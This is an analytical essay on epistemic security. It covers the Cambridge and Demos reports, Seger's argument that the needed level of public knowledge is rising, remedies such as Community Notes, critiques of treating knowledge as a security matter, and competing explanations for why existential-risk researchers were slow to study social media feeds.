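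| Monitor information systems for attacks during crises | Tracking of new platforms and of claims that could undermine a response |
| Map whole systems and rehearse attacks on them | "Red-teaming", in which experts plan as an adversary would |
| Build relationships with experts before a crisis | Advisers from journalism, psychology and other professions |
| Invest in research groups that combine disciplines | Institutions that train specialists in epistemic security |

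Only the first three recommendations would directly change what the public sees. The others would help governments understand the problem and prepare for it. This caution follows from *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, which warns against treating the subject as a "laundry list" of threats, each with its own narrow fix, because fixing one weakness can make another worse. CSER also conceded that its recommendations were unlikely to come close to solving the problem of false information in a pandemic.

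### Why the required level may be rising

By 2022 Seger had moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. She was investigating whether AI's effects on public knowledge create or worsen paths to existential catastrophe, a question the 2020 report had not settled, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Seger*. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, a paper for a Stanford conference on existential risk, Seger (2023) argued that the field should make epistemic security a priority. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Unusually, she did not base her argument on a claim that the present state of public knowledge was especially bad or likely to get much worse.

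Her argument has five steps:

1. To handle a crisis, a society has to prepare for it or respond to it effectively, which requires reliable information that people can recognize and act on.
2. There is therefore a minimum level of epistemic security, which Seger calls the threshold, below which the society can't cope with the dangers it faces.
3. The threshold is rising.
4. A society whose epistemic security stays the same will in time fall below the threshold.
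5. Raising epistemic security would help against many dangers at once, so it deserves priority.

A sketch with invented units shows the gap opening.

```
Level
 80 |                                /  needed
    |                            /
 70 |                        /
    |                    /         gap
 60 |----------------X----------------  actual
    |            /
 50 |        /
    |    /
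 40 |/
    +----------------------------------
     0               20              40   years
```

The level the society needs starts at 40 and rises by one unit a year, while the actual level stays at 60. The needed level reaches the actual level after 20 years, even though the society's information has not deteriorated. If the actual level rose by half a unit a year, the needed level would still reach it, after 40 years.

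Seger's argument therefore doesn't depend on social media having done harm, but any harm would make the problem more urgent. If feeds had lowered the actual level from 60 to 50 at the start and it had stayed there, the gap would open after 10 years instead of 20.

The argument depends on the third step. The best reason to accept it is that newer dangers may leave less time and require more people to cooperate. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, and stopping it might require most of humanity to change its behavior. But technology can also lower the threshold. In the December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger mentions that a well-aimed rocket might divert an asteroid. A space agency could launch one without persuading the public. A city with good air filters in its schools and offices would depend less on persuading people to wear masks. It would be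 more accurate to draw a separate line for each danger, and some may slope downward.

In the same article, she wrote that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because science produces more useful knowledge and people can share it faster. The difficulty is telling that knowledge apart from everything else. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of the Stanford conference by its organizers, lists the three features she distinguished: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive recipients are to information. A society can therefore improve on one and get worse on another, which a single measure would hide.

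### How to measure the two lines

The required level is easiest to measure for a disease. The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022) points out that beating the coronavirus required most people to accept a vaccine, and that few democracies would make it mandatory. Epidemiologists have a simple formula for how many people that is. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, and the vaccine blocks a share e of infections, an epidemic stops growing once the vaccinated share reaches

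(1 − 1/R) ÷ e

With R = 3 and a vaccine that blocks 90 percent of infections, 74 percent of people have to accept it. With R = 6, the figure is 93 percent. A country where 80 percent of people would accept a vaccine could stop the slower disease but not the faster one. Public trust would be identical in both cases, just as the flat line in the sketch requires. (The formula ignores immunity from earlier infection and assumes that people mix evenly.)

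The actual level of epistemic security is harder to measure. Surveys of trust are of limited use because high trust is desirable only if the government deserves it. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) reports that only 43 percent of Britons believe their government is trustworthy, but a higher figure could also mean that more people believed a dishonest government and were badly informed.

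It would be better to test performance by measuring how long a correct safety message takes to reach nine-tenths of a town, how many people can tell it from a forged one, and how many then follow it. Governments could collect this data during the emergency drills they already run. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) covers a proposal by the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) for indicators that would show when an AI-related information threat had become serious enough for the government to step in. These indicators would help a duty officer during an emergency, but they would not measure what a society needs in advance.

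Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin proposed a broader diagnosis in *Verification, deliberation, accountability* (October 2025). They asked whether a democracy performs the three functions in the title, and whether it is working, hollowing out or only simulating democracy. Their categories could help compare countries, but they don't give a number to plot against the rising line. Nobody has yet measured both lines for the same society over time, so Seger's gap remains a hypothesis.

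### From Cambridge to Westminster

Carla Zoe Cremer was a visiting student in Cambridge in 2018–19, during Avin's workshops, although her research there was on models of progress in AI. In 2022 she advised the British government on epistemic security, but the effect of such advice on later policy is hard to trace. Seger's influence is clearer, because she became a director at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, and continued to work on the subject there.

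The date in the title of Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) is the year by which Britain must hold its next general election. Existential risk was no longer part of the argument. Demos identified four weaknesses: the move of nearly all communication online, a weakened news industry, foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. It called for a new analysis of the threats, clearer responsibility within government, stronger regulation, support for domestic news, and better protection for elections and candidates. These are ordinary tasks for ministers, which made epistemic security easier to present in Westminster.

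Demos returned to crises in January 2026. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, written with five co-authors and in partnership with CETaS, used much the same method as the Cambridge workshops. In September 2025, 30 experts from industry, universities and government worked through four scenarios:

- a financial crash
- a chemical attack by the far right, followed by fabricated evidence blaming a minority
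- the breakdown of the legal system after AI corrupts its records and evidence
- a foreign technology power's use of its control over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services

In the financial scenario, a hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Investigators then discover small but real thefts from accounts, which trolls present as proof of a cover-up. Faked videos of trusted financial commentators tell people to withdraw their money. Banking apps fail under the load, which seems to confirm the stories, and the panic is complete when one bank asks the Treasury for emergency support.

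Seger defended each step as plausible by citing real cases. In 2019 false rumors about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and led customers to withdraw money, helped by a real fall in its share price. A deepfake of the consumer adviser Martin Lewis led one person to put £76,000 into a nonexistent investment fund. These cases support the individual steps better than the whole chain. Metro Bank remained solvent, and deceiving one investor is much easier than emptying a country's banks. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 12 percent chance of happening.

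The participants then tried out remedies on their maps. Seven areas for action emerged in all four scenarios:

1. local and regional news
2. media literacy
3. ways to verify where content came from, such as digital signatures and watermarks
4. cybersecurity
5. management of AI risks
6. crisis protocols for online platforms
7. government planning for emergencies that involve information

Seger stressed that none of these would be enough alone, and described moves such as taking government communications off X as narrow or symbolic.

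### Tools for public reasoning

Others in the field have tried to improve public knowledge directly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, launched a news site called Improve the News in 2020. It used machine learning to sort articles and gave readers sliders to choose their own mix, from left to right and from supportive of the establishment to critical of it. Tegmark and Samantha D'Alonzo described the underlying research in a paper on media bias. They used about a million articles from roughly a hundred newspapers and had a computer predict which newspaper had published an article from its phrases alone. The patterns largely matched people's judgments of the newspapers' biases.

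The site later became Verity, which summarizes the facts of a story and gives the competing interpretations separately. Some of its stories also include a probability from Metaculus, a forecasting site popular with rationalists. Tegmark thus gave readers the control over selection that Pariser had complained of losing. But only readers who already care about bias will use such a site, and they probably need it least.

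Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), reaches people who have not looked for it. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A simple vote would let the larger political camp win, so the software estimates how helpful a note would be if political sympathy played no part:

predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

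The formula infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about politics. In a hypothetical vote, 90 percent of raters belong to one camp. Everyone in that camp finds note A helpful, and nobody in the other camp does. Eighty percent of each camp finds note B helpful. Note A wins a simple vote by 90 percent to 80, but if both camps count equally, A scores 50 percent and B still scores 80. The formula has a similar effect because the viewpoint term accounts for most of A's support, which leaves A with a lower helpfulness score.

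The method is slow, however, because a note needs ratings from people who usually disagree. Notes often appear many hours after the post, which is a serious weakness during a riot. Demos has studied how well they worked during Britain's 2024 disorder, according to a Tech Policy Press profile of Hannah Perry, who runs Demos's digital work.

More recent programs have turned to AI models. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organization of Tegmark's institute that helps start new projects, ran a paid twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Its fellows built prototypes to help people assess claims, make forecasts and reach agreements. At the Stanford conference two years earlier, Vicky Chuqiao Yang and Anders Sandberg had given a reason for such work, arguing that better information infrastructure could help groups of people survive an existential crisis.

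Building these tools is the positive counterpart of epistemic security, since it tries to improve how well a society reasons instead of only protecting it. It also suits the field's technical skills better than media policy does. None of the tools has yet been shown to improve a country's response to an emergency. An AI model that many people relied on to check claims would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to mislead them all at once.

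### Is knowledge a security matter?

Scholars of international relations call it "securitization" when officials present a subject as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in a 1998 book, arguing that calling something a security matter helps governments justify measures the public would otherwise reject. This is more dangerous when the subject is knowledge, because the officials who decide which claims are threats may be the ones those claims embarrass.

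The origin of COVID-19 is an uncomfortable example. CSER's account of the 2020 report listed claims about the virus's "origins and malicious spread" among its examples of misinformation. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts that called the virus man-made. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was a more likely origin than natural spread. Moderators working quickly can easily confuse the claim that the virus escaped by accident with the claim that it was released deliberately. Vorlíček (2026), in *Between conspiracy and critique*, uses this controversy to examine how a scientific dispute can become a security matter and how people came to challenge the authority of global health institutions.

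The same objection applies to the Cambridge suggestion of penalties for knowing falsehoods. Britain has since created a similar offense, on the advice of its Law Commission. The Online Safety Act of 2023 makes it a crime to send a message one knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial harm. After the riots of 2024, a court jailed a man for three months for pretending in a live video that he was running from a mob in Derby. Police also arrested a woman who had posted a false name for the Southport attacker with the words "if this is true", but took no further action because the law requires the sender to know that the message is false.

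Supporters of epistemic security have some good replies. The Cambridge researchers treated the silencing of good sources as a failure in its own right. Most of the seven areas in the 2026 report involve adding reliable information or protecting the systems that carry it, without removing anything. Seger acknowledged the possible harms of securitizing knowledge in a 2024 podcast, Futurized's *Epistemic Security*. In a Canadian philosophy dissertation, Buzzell (2023) calls for an "ethics of cognitive security" to examine how democratic states use their power against information threats.

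Talking about rights rather than security might avoid some of the danger. *Why We Need Epistemic Rights* starts from what citizens are owed, including equal access to relevant information. The two approaches often recommend the same thing, such as quick and accurate announcements after an attack, but they differ when the truth is alarming. An official worried about panic might delay the news that hospitals are nearly full, even though a right to information would require its release.

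The security label also attracts political opposition. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. It suspended the board three weeks later, after opponents called the board a ministry of truth, and abolished it that August. Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023) quotes researchers who thought one side of politics, mainly in the United States, seemed more threatened by research on misinformation than by misinformation itself. Measures that depend on broad trust are unlikely to work if half the country sees them as the other party's project.

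### Breadth and evidence

Seger's examples of epistemic threats include influence operations, the loss of trust in experts and extreme polarization. The 2026 scenarios added failing bank software and dependence on foreign technology companies. Almost every badly handled crisis involves somebody who did not know or believe something, so an analyst can nearly always find an epistemic cause afterwards. This makes epistemic security hard to test as an explanation, and the Stanford organizers added to the difficulty by calling it a "fix all" strategy.

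Researchers can test the parts of epistemic security. Suppose half the residents of a town ignore a flood warning. They may never have received it, they may have seen a false message that the danger had passed, or they may have received the right message and disbelieved it. These explanations correspond to Seger's three features and call for different remedies: more sirens, faster corrections or a trusted messenger. Researchers could try each remedy in some towns and not in others. The broad term is then useful as a name for the research area, but not as an explanation of an event.

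The scenario workshops produced no such evidence. Seger wrote that similar exercises had anticipated the communication failures of the pandemic and events resembling the Southport riots. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. While officials released little information, false stories about the attacker's identity spread online, and crowds attacked Muslims and migrants in several towns.

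The Cambridge participants deserve some credit for devising their pandemic scenario before COVID-19. But pandemics had been on the field's lists of risks since 2002, and in October 2019 an American exercise called Event 201 also rehearsed how false information would hamper the response to a new coronavirus. The participants attached no probabilities to their six scenarios, so no one can score them as forecasts. The riots were also far smaller than the ethnic cleansing in the scenario that most resembles them.

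A workshop can be useful without predicting events, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit without predicting a fire. It can show, for example, that nobody in government is responsible for answering a rumor about the banks. But Demos went further when it described its seven areas as probably the most efficient targets for action. Ranking them by efficiency requires evidence about costs and effects, which agreement among 30 experts does not provide. The method also steers participants toward defenses. The newsletter distillations/constellations asked whether experts would choose different priorities if they imagined a society that had solved the problem, and suggested that regular dinners with neighbors might help.

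### What governments have adopted

According to the House of Lords Library, the World Economic Forum's survey of January 2026 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the second most severe risk of the next two years. In 2013, it was not among the Forum's top five. Several governments have also built institutions to deal with such threats. In 2021 France set up an agency to detect foreign digital interference, and in 2022 Sweden revived a Cold War institution as its Psychological Defence Agency. Both governments were responding to foreign influence, not to the Cambridge project.

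In Britain, where the researchers had the best access, adoption has been limited. Rishi Sunak's government created a Defending Democracy Taskforce in 2022 to deal mainly with foreign interference. In 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the taskforce had assessed the implications of the Demos work. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025), security minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the Online Safety Act and said his officials had been in touch with Demos to learn more, but he announced no change of policy.

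Perry (2026), in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, credited Keir Starmer's outgoing government with funding for local news, a promise of a permanent charter for the BBC, and plans to make trustworthy news more prominent online. These match parts of the Demos program, though ministers had other reasons for them, such as the decline of local newspapers. She asked Andy Burnham's new government to adopt the parts most directly related to crises, by including information emergencies in national contingency planning and having the regulator Ofcom enforce crisis protocols that platforms could otherwise ignore. Both were still proposals in July 2026, nearly eight years after the first Cambridge workshop.

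## Why attention came late: the competing explanations

When the Cambridge workshops on epistemic security began in October 2018, Pariser's book on personalized feeds was already seven years old. People in and around the field have offered several reasons for the delay, from how researchers listed dangers to how their funders made their money. More than one may be true, but each implies something different about who would have noticed the problem first and when, so each can be checked against the record.

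### Surveys organized by hazard

Someone listing the things that could destroy humanity will write down asteroids, viruses and bombs, but a condition that makes people worse at dealing with all three has no obvious place on the list.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives the fullest criticism of this habit from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They complained that most of the field's texts treat a risk as only a hazard, and warned that a field searching for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Specialists in climate change and natural disasters count at least four components of risk. In a pandemic, the hazard is the virus, exposure is how many people it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when it does. The fourth component, response, covers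 the harm that countermeasures may do. Public distrust spread by a social media feed would count as a vulnerability, and heavy-handed censorship as a response risk.

If the lists were to blame, they should also have left out other risk factors, but Pamlin and Armstrong gave poverty and population growth their own headings in 2015. However, researchers who sorted dangers differently did reach social media sooner, as we would expect if the lists mattered. Shahar Avin was lead author on the Cambridge classification that included failures to prevent or contain a disaster, and he later led the workshops on epistemic security. But he was also joint lead author on the report on malicious uses of AI, and he may have come to the subject through that work instead.

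Few others adopted such schemes. Cremer and Kemp found that by May 2021, other authors had cited Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers a total of 1,046 times, but a 2018 paper that divided risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure only 24 times. They called the comparison imperfect. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but Bostrom's still averaged about 39 a year each, compared with about eight for the newer paper.

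However, a better framework would not have been enough by itself, because someone still had to think of including social media. Cremer and Kemp had such a framework and wrote five years after the votes of 2016, yet their paper does not discuss it. They mention epistemic security once, as an example of the field's fondness for the language of security.

The paper drew a mixed response when Cremer (2021) introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One reader thought it was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much, and that it often gave a citation or two for a criticism instead of arguing for it. The objection matters here because the paper shows that the surveys used hazards as headings, but doesn't show that this caused the omissions. Researchers with little interest in politics would probably have chosen the same headings.

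### A search for extinction and future technology

Bostrom's calculation gives enormous weight to permanent losses, so researchers who accept it have little reason to study a harm that people can reverse. If this caused the delay, organizations that also cared about lesser disasters should have noticed the effects of social media sooner.

Open Philanthropy is a good test case because it did not concentrate only on extinction. Beckstead, who worked there, explained why in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). He associated the narrower approach with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Its supporters assumed that humanity would eventually recover from anything that left survivors. Beckstead doubted this because nobody fully understands what caused the scientific and social progress of the past few centuries, and no disaster during that time killed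 a large share of the world's population. He compared humanity to a sapling tended by someone who has hardly ever grown a tree and can't be sure it will still become a redwood after losing 40 percent of its branches.

His case for including lesser disasters is easy to put into numbers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of killing hundreds of millions of people this century and a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. If civilization has a 5 percent chance of never recovering from the lesser disaster, that disaster threatens the long-term future as much as extinction does:

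10% × 5% = 0.5%

The funder therefore had an explicit reason, 15 months before the American election, to look beyond extinction. Beckstead even discussed culture and institutions, citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in which people ran experiments and questioned authority. Beckstead feared that a catastrophe could destroy such a culture, but he did not discuss whether a decline in the culture could make a catastrophe more likely. The dangers he named were pandemics, nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, climate change, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, much the same as those in the surveys.

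The extinction standard therefore cannot fully explain the delay, although a high threshold, such as hundreds of millions of deaths, may still have mattered. No one in 2015 attributed anywhere near that many deaths to social media feeds. The World Economic Forum, which did list misinformation, asked about damage over only ten years.

The preference for future technology fits the record better. The surveys included existing dangers such as nuclear war, but when the field took up online persuasion, it did so through AI. Its 2018 report was about malicious uses of AI, the first Cambridge workshops were about machine learning in propaganda, and Vendrov and Nixon ranked work on feeds highly mainly as practice for making advanced AI safe. Researchers seem to have become interested in social media once they could treat it as an early version of a danger they already feared from AI.

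Some effective altruists would not consider the delay a fault. One replied to Cremer and Kemp that people with different ethical views can specialize, with those who care most about the far future working on it and the many others who care about the present doing everything else. This division of labor is reasonable for harms that affect only the present. It works less well for risk factors, because specialists in present harms have no particular reason to ask how a divided public would cope with an engineered virus.

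### The norm against political argument

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people evolved in groups where losing a political argument could be fatal, and that they still treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every one on their own side and attacking every one that might help the other. He advised anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid current politics, and to use Louis XVI if the point needed a political example.

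One of the examples Yudkowsky criticized was a standard puzzle in artificial intelligence. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought the example would distract students and make Republicans feel unwelcome in the subject. But he also wrote that he was not telling people to be apolitical, and that they should apply their rationality to politics as individuals.

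Many rationalists took the title "Politics is the Mind-Killer" as a broader rule, and others objected to it. A LessWrong post of January 2012 called the slogan itself a mind-killer, and another asked in March 2019 whether it had been one. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an anonymous Forum post from August 2025, extended the complaint to effective altruism. Its writer suspected that the slogan had persuaded many people not to bother trying to be rational about politics. The post also gave more practical reasons for silence. Political argument can antagonize officials whose help an organization needs, and American law bars most charities from campaigning for candidates.

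The timing suggests that the norm against political argument was not the main cause of the delay. Before 2016, people could discuss feed algorithms without taking a party's side. Pariser was on the left, but his complaint was that he no longer saw conservatives' posts. After Trump's victory, the subject became intensely partisan. The norm should therefore have allowed discussion before 2016 and discouraged it afterwards, but the reverse happened. In October 2017, someone posted a proposal on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to make "anti-tribalism" a priority, with a link to Yudkowsky's essay. Scott Alexander had written at length about Ferguson and PETA in 2014, for much the same readers, without losing them.

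The norm may have affected *how* the field eventually approached the subject, since researchers can discuss hostile states, machine-written propaganda and epistemic security without naming a domestic party. It probably had little influence on the surveys, because most of them came from academics and foundations rather than from LessWrong, and they already covered totalitarianism and bad global governance.

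### Missing disciplines

People tend to notice the dangers their training prepares them to see. The Future of Humanity Institute said its researchers came from disciplines such as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Cremer and Kemp thought analytic moral philosophers dominated the field "at the highest levels". Such a group might treat false beliefs as errors in individual reasoning, as Yudkowsky did in his 2008 chapter, and pay less attention to the newspapers, platforms and parties that spread them.

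But it is not obvious which experts the field lacked. The outside warnings before 2016 came from two law professors (Sunstein and Zittrain), a sociologist (Tufekci), a campaigner (Pariser) and two writers (Morozov and Chen). None was a political scientist. Many political scientists and communication researchers were cautious about such claims because studies going back to the 1940 American election had repeatedly found that the media changed few people's votes. If the Oxford institute had hired one of them in 2012, it might have heard a well-informed argument for ignoring feeds, which would still have been better than not considering them.

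The field also did not need new disciplines to begin this work. Elizabeth Seger, who led the Cambridge report on epistemic security, was trained in the philosophy of science. Bryan Caplan was an expert on voters' mistaken beliefs, yet in his 2008 chapter he wrote almost nothing about how those beliefs spread. Training probably affected what researchers read and whom they invited to workshops, but these cases suggest that it did not determine which problems they could notice.

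The World Economic Forum's 2013 list of risks is the best evidence for this explanation. The Forum consulted people from business, government, universities and elsewhere, and its list included misinformation. But it also used a lower threshold for harm and had room for many more risks, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which of these three differences mattered.

### Money and friendships in Silicon Valley

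The most serious allegation concerns the field's funders. Open Philanthropy's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, who made most of his fortune from Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Peter Thiel became Facebook's first outside investor in 2004 and sat on its board from 2005 to 2022. He also gave more than $1 million to MIRI and its predecessor, the Singularity Institute.

Open Philanthropy became the largest single funder of effective altruism, according to *Giving in the Light of Reason* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. When Cremer and Kemp checked Open Philanthropy's database in December 2021, it listed $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risk projects. The Future of Humanity Institute had received more than $14 million.

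Critics describe two ways these ties could have kept researchers from studying social media feeds. One is fear of losing money. Some effective altruists have argued that a movement dependent on one or two people who made their fortunes in disruptive technology is less likely to criticize what that technology does to society. The other is a shared outlook, which would have this effect even if nobody feared losing money. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) describes the movement's early figures, Moskovitz among them, as connected by social class, profession and a technocratic view of the world. Cremer and Kemp thought the field's dominant ideas closely resembled the "Californian Ideology", a term two British academics coined in 1995 for Silicon Valley's mixture of free-market economics and faith in technology. In the book chapter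 version of their work, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that those ideas suit the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

The best evidence of fear comes from Cremer's post. She wrote that the paper was in its 28th version and that roughly 20 or more reviewers had seen it. She also wrote that some senior scholars privately told her and her co-author that people could lose their funding for criticizing effective altruism's central figures, and tried to prevent the paper's publication. Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified.

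Several funders answered her publicly. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologized for what they had been through and offered to pay for more criticism. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had warned them about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances have some value, but a grantee can't easily verify them, and they came after people had apparently believed the opposite for years.

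Open Philanthropy had acknowledged a milder form of the problem. Its *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* warns that staff risk "influencing and distorting grantees' work" even when they only mean to give feedback. A grantee who hears that some activity would be good may return with a major proposal for it, despite having good reasons to think it a bad idea. Donors' preferences have also limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation decided to stop funding a few areas and not to enter new ones for the time being. It did not plan to fund work on whether digital minds could have moral standing, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

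The critics cite no grant decision, email or memo in which a funder discouraged work on social media, and none of their evidence is about Facebook. Cremer was worried about scholars who feared offending prominent effective altruists, and the 2024 decision came long after the period in question.

The order of events also counts against money as the original cause. Bostrom published his list of existential risks two years before Facebook existed. The Oxford institute began in 2005 with money from James Martin, who gave the university more than £70 million in total, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Moskovitz's grants therefore cannot explain why the institute's 2008 book does not discuss social media. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* notes, and most of its large grants to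 the field came later. The field began to discuss social media while it was becoming more dependent on a Facebook fortune. One of the grantees, 80,000 Hours, published a long and friendly interview with Tristan Harris in 2020.

The Global Challenges Foundation was funded by a Swedish investor with no comparable connection to Facebook, yet its surveys also had no heading for information or public opinion, even in 2018.

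Some people with ties to Facebook spoke up about its harms, and their ties sometimes helped them see the problem early. Roger McNamee, who had invested in the company early and knew its leaders, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he sent Zuckerberg and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, a draft article on 30 October 2016, nine days before the election. It warned that the company's business model and algorithms were allowing "bad actors to harm innocent people". He felt that they treated this as a public-relations problem. In 2019 Chris Hughes, another of Facebook's founders, wrote an essay calling the company a threat to the economy and democracy, according to a summary in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library. But both men were rich and did not need grants, so their example is weak evidence about a young researcher on a two-year contract.

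Moskovitz's defenders point out that he left Facebook long ago to run another software company, Asana, and that every funding source brings some conflict of interest. They also argue that social media would be unlikely to rank among effective altruism's priorities, whoever paid for the research. But here they assume how social media would rank, which the research would have had to determine.

The claim about a shared outlook is harder to test. These researchers did criticize Silicon Valley, warning for years that its most ambitious project, advanced AI, might kill everyone. But they worried mainly about machines that escape their makers' control. A feed that does what an advertising company wants is a different kind of problem, and people who admire technology founders might be slower to see it. Cremer and Kemp similarly wrote that the field gives too little attention to the political and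 economic forces that produce dangerous technologies.

### Optimism after 2011

In early 2011, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Facebook to organize, and many commentators credited social media with helping to bring down both governments. If existential-risk researchers were late only because they shared this optimism, they should have changed their minds around the same time as everyone else.

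The existential-risk field's first major report on online persuasion came about fifteen months after the 2016 election. Even some of the people who had built Facebook took about a year to criticize it publicly. *Facebook Is ‘Ripping Apart’ Society, Former Executive Warns* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Sean Parker, the company's first president, had begun to speak publicly in November 2017 about its effect on children's brains. Parker called the site a "social-validation feedback loop" that exploited a weakness in human psychology.

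However, optimism was never universal. Morozov published *The Net Delusion* in the same month that Tunisia's president fled. The World Economic Forum issued its warning two years later, and Facebook's experiment on users' emotions caused an international scandal in 2014. Existential-risk researchers had also shown that they could resist popular opinion about a technology by worrying about superintelligent machines when most computer scientists thought the idea absurd. Optimism explains why no outside pressure forced them to consider feeds before 2016, but not why they didn't extend their usual suspicion of new technology to social media.

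### A judgment that nobody published

Researchers may also have been silent about social media before 2016 because they had considered it and decided it was not worth their time, for the reasons that Kokotajlo and others gave later.

A decision to give social media feeds low priority should have left some written trace, because these organizations often recorded what they rejected. Pamlin and Armstrong explained their exclusions, and the Global Priorities Project published some of its discarded proposals. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy released a spreadsheet summarizing its conclusions on a range of possible catastrophes. The detailed arguments for giving feeds low priority, however, date from 2019 to 2021, when the field already faced complaints that it had neglected them. These arguments may be correct, but they are poor evidence of what anyone thought before the complaints.

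The lack of a written record does not prove that researchers never considered the subject, because people rarely write down why they did not pursue an idea that came up in conversation. *Politics is an EA blindspot* claims that effective altruists discuss politics to some extent in private and almost never in public. If that was also true in 2014, the published record understates how much they had thought about it. But colleagues could not check an unrecorded private judgment or revise it when the evidence changed, so it would excuse the individuals more than the field.

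### Which explanations the record can separate

The evidence rules out two of these explanations as the original cause. Facebook money arrived too late, and a norm against political argument should have had the opposite effect on the timing. The Global Challenges Foundation had neither Facebook money nor a rationalist readership, yet it omitted the same subject for longer, which counts against both explanations. Either could still have slowed the work after 2016.

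General optimism explains much of the timing, but not why outsiders gave warnings before the field did. The best candidates for explaining that gap are the field's hazard lists, its focus on future technologies and its narrow range of disciplines. Their effects cannot be separated using the published record, because the same small group chose the lists, preferred the technologies and hired the staff, so each habit may have produced the others. Cambridge took up the subject first, but it differed from Oxford in several ways at once, so comparing the two does not isolate the cause.

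My own ranking is not needed to see what would help, since most of the useful documents probably still exist.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's files on declined grants, 2012–2018 | Whether anyone asked for money to study feeds, and why staff refused |
| Its surveys of grantees | Whether grantees avoided criticizing technology companies |
| The Global Priorities Project's full list of 107 proposals | Whether the first cut removed an idea about online information |
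| Notes from Pamlin and Armstrong's workshops of January 2014 | Whether participants discussed the World Economic Forum's chapter |
| The Cambridge centre's plans for 2016–2018 | Whether epistemic security grew out of its classification of risks or its work on AI |
| Archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum | How many posts dealt with feeds each year, and how readers voted on them |

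Researchers could start with the forum archives, which anyone can study without permission. If posts about social media feeds were common before 2016 but got unusually few votes, the norm against discussing politics would look more important than it does now. If hardly anyone wrote such posts, the cause must be what members noticed or thought worth writing about.

A single refusal in the grant files would prove little, because Open Philanthropy turns down most of what it considers. Staff members' reasons at the time would matter more, especially if the staff had funded similar work on a technology in which their donors had no stake.

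Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is something like an oral history of the Oxford institute, which he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. But anyone asked today why they ignored social media in 2013 knows what happened in 2016, and may misremember their reason as better than it was. An interviewer would do better to start with narrower questions, such as whether the person had read Pariser or Morozov, who recommended the book, and whether they mentioned it to a colleague.

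## How much harm feeds have done: the evidence

Existential-risk researchers missed a serious danger only if feeds make politics or public knowledge worse and that decline makes societies worse at handling catastrophes. Strong evidence for one effect can't make up for weak evidence for the other. Researchers have tested the first much more thoroughly, because they can randomly choose thousands of people, change their feeds, and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same.

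### What people see

Alarming figures about misinformation often leave out how much else people saw. Facebook said, for example, that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency might have reached 126 million people. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, point out that these posts made up about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or one item in 25,000. Someone who saw 250 items a day would have come across one about every 100 days.

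Exposure was also uneven. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and exposure had no measurable link to changes in people's attitudes or votes. Budak and colleagues found much the same pattern for unreliable news sites, extremist YouTube channels and content hostile to vaccines. Most people saw little of this material, while a small group, usually people who already held extreme views, saw a lot. In one study, only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. Budak and colleagues concluded that what audiences wanted mattered more than what algorithms promoted.

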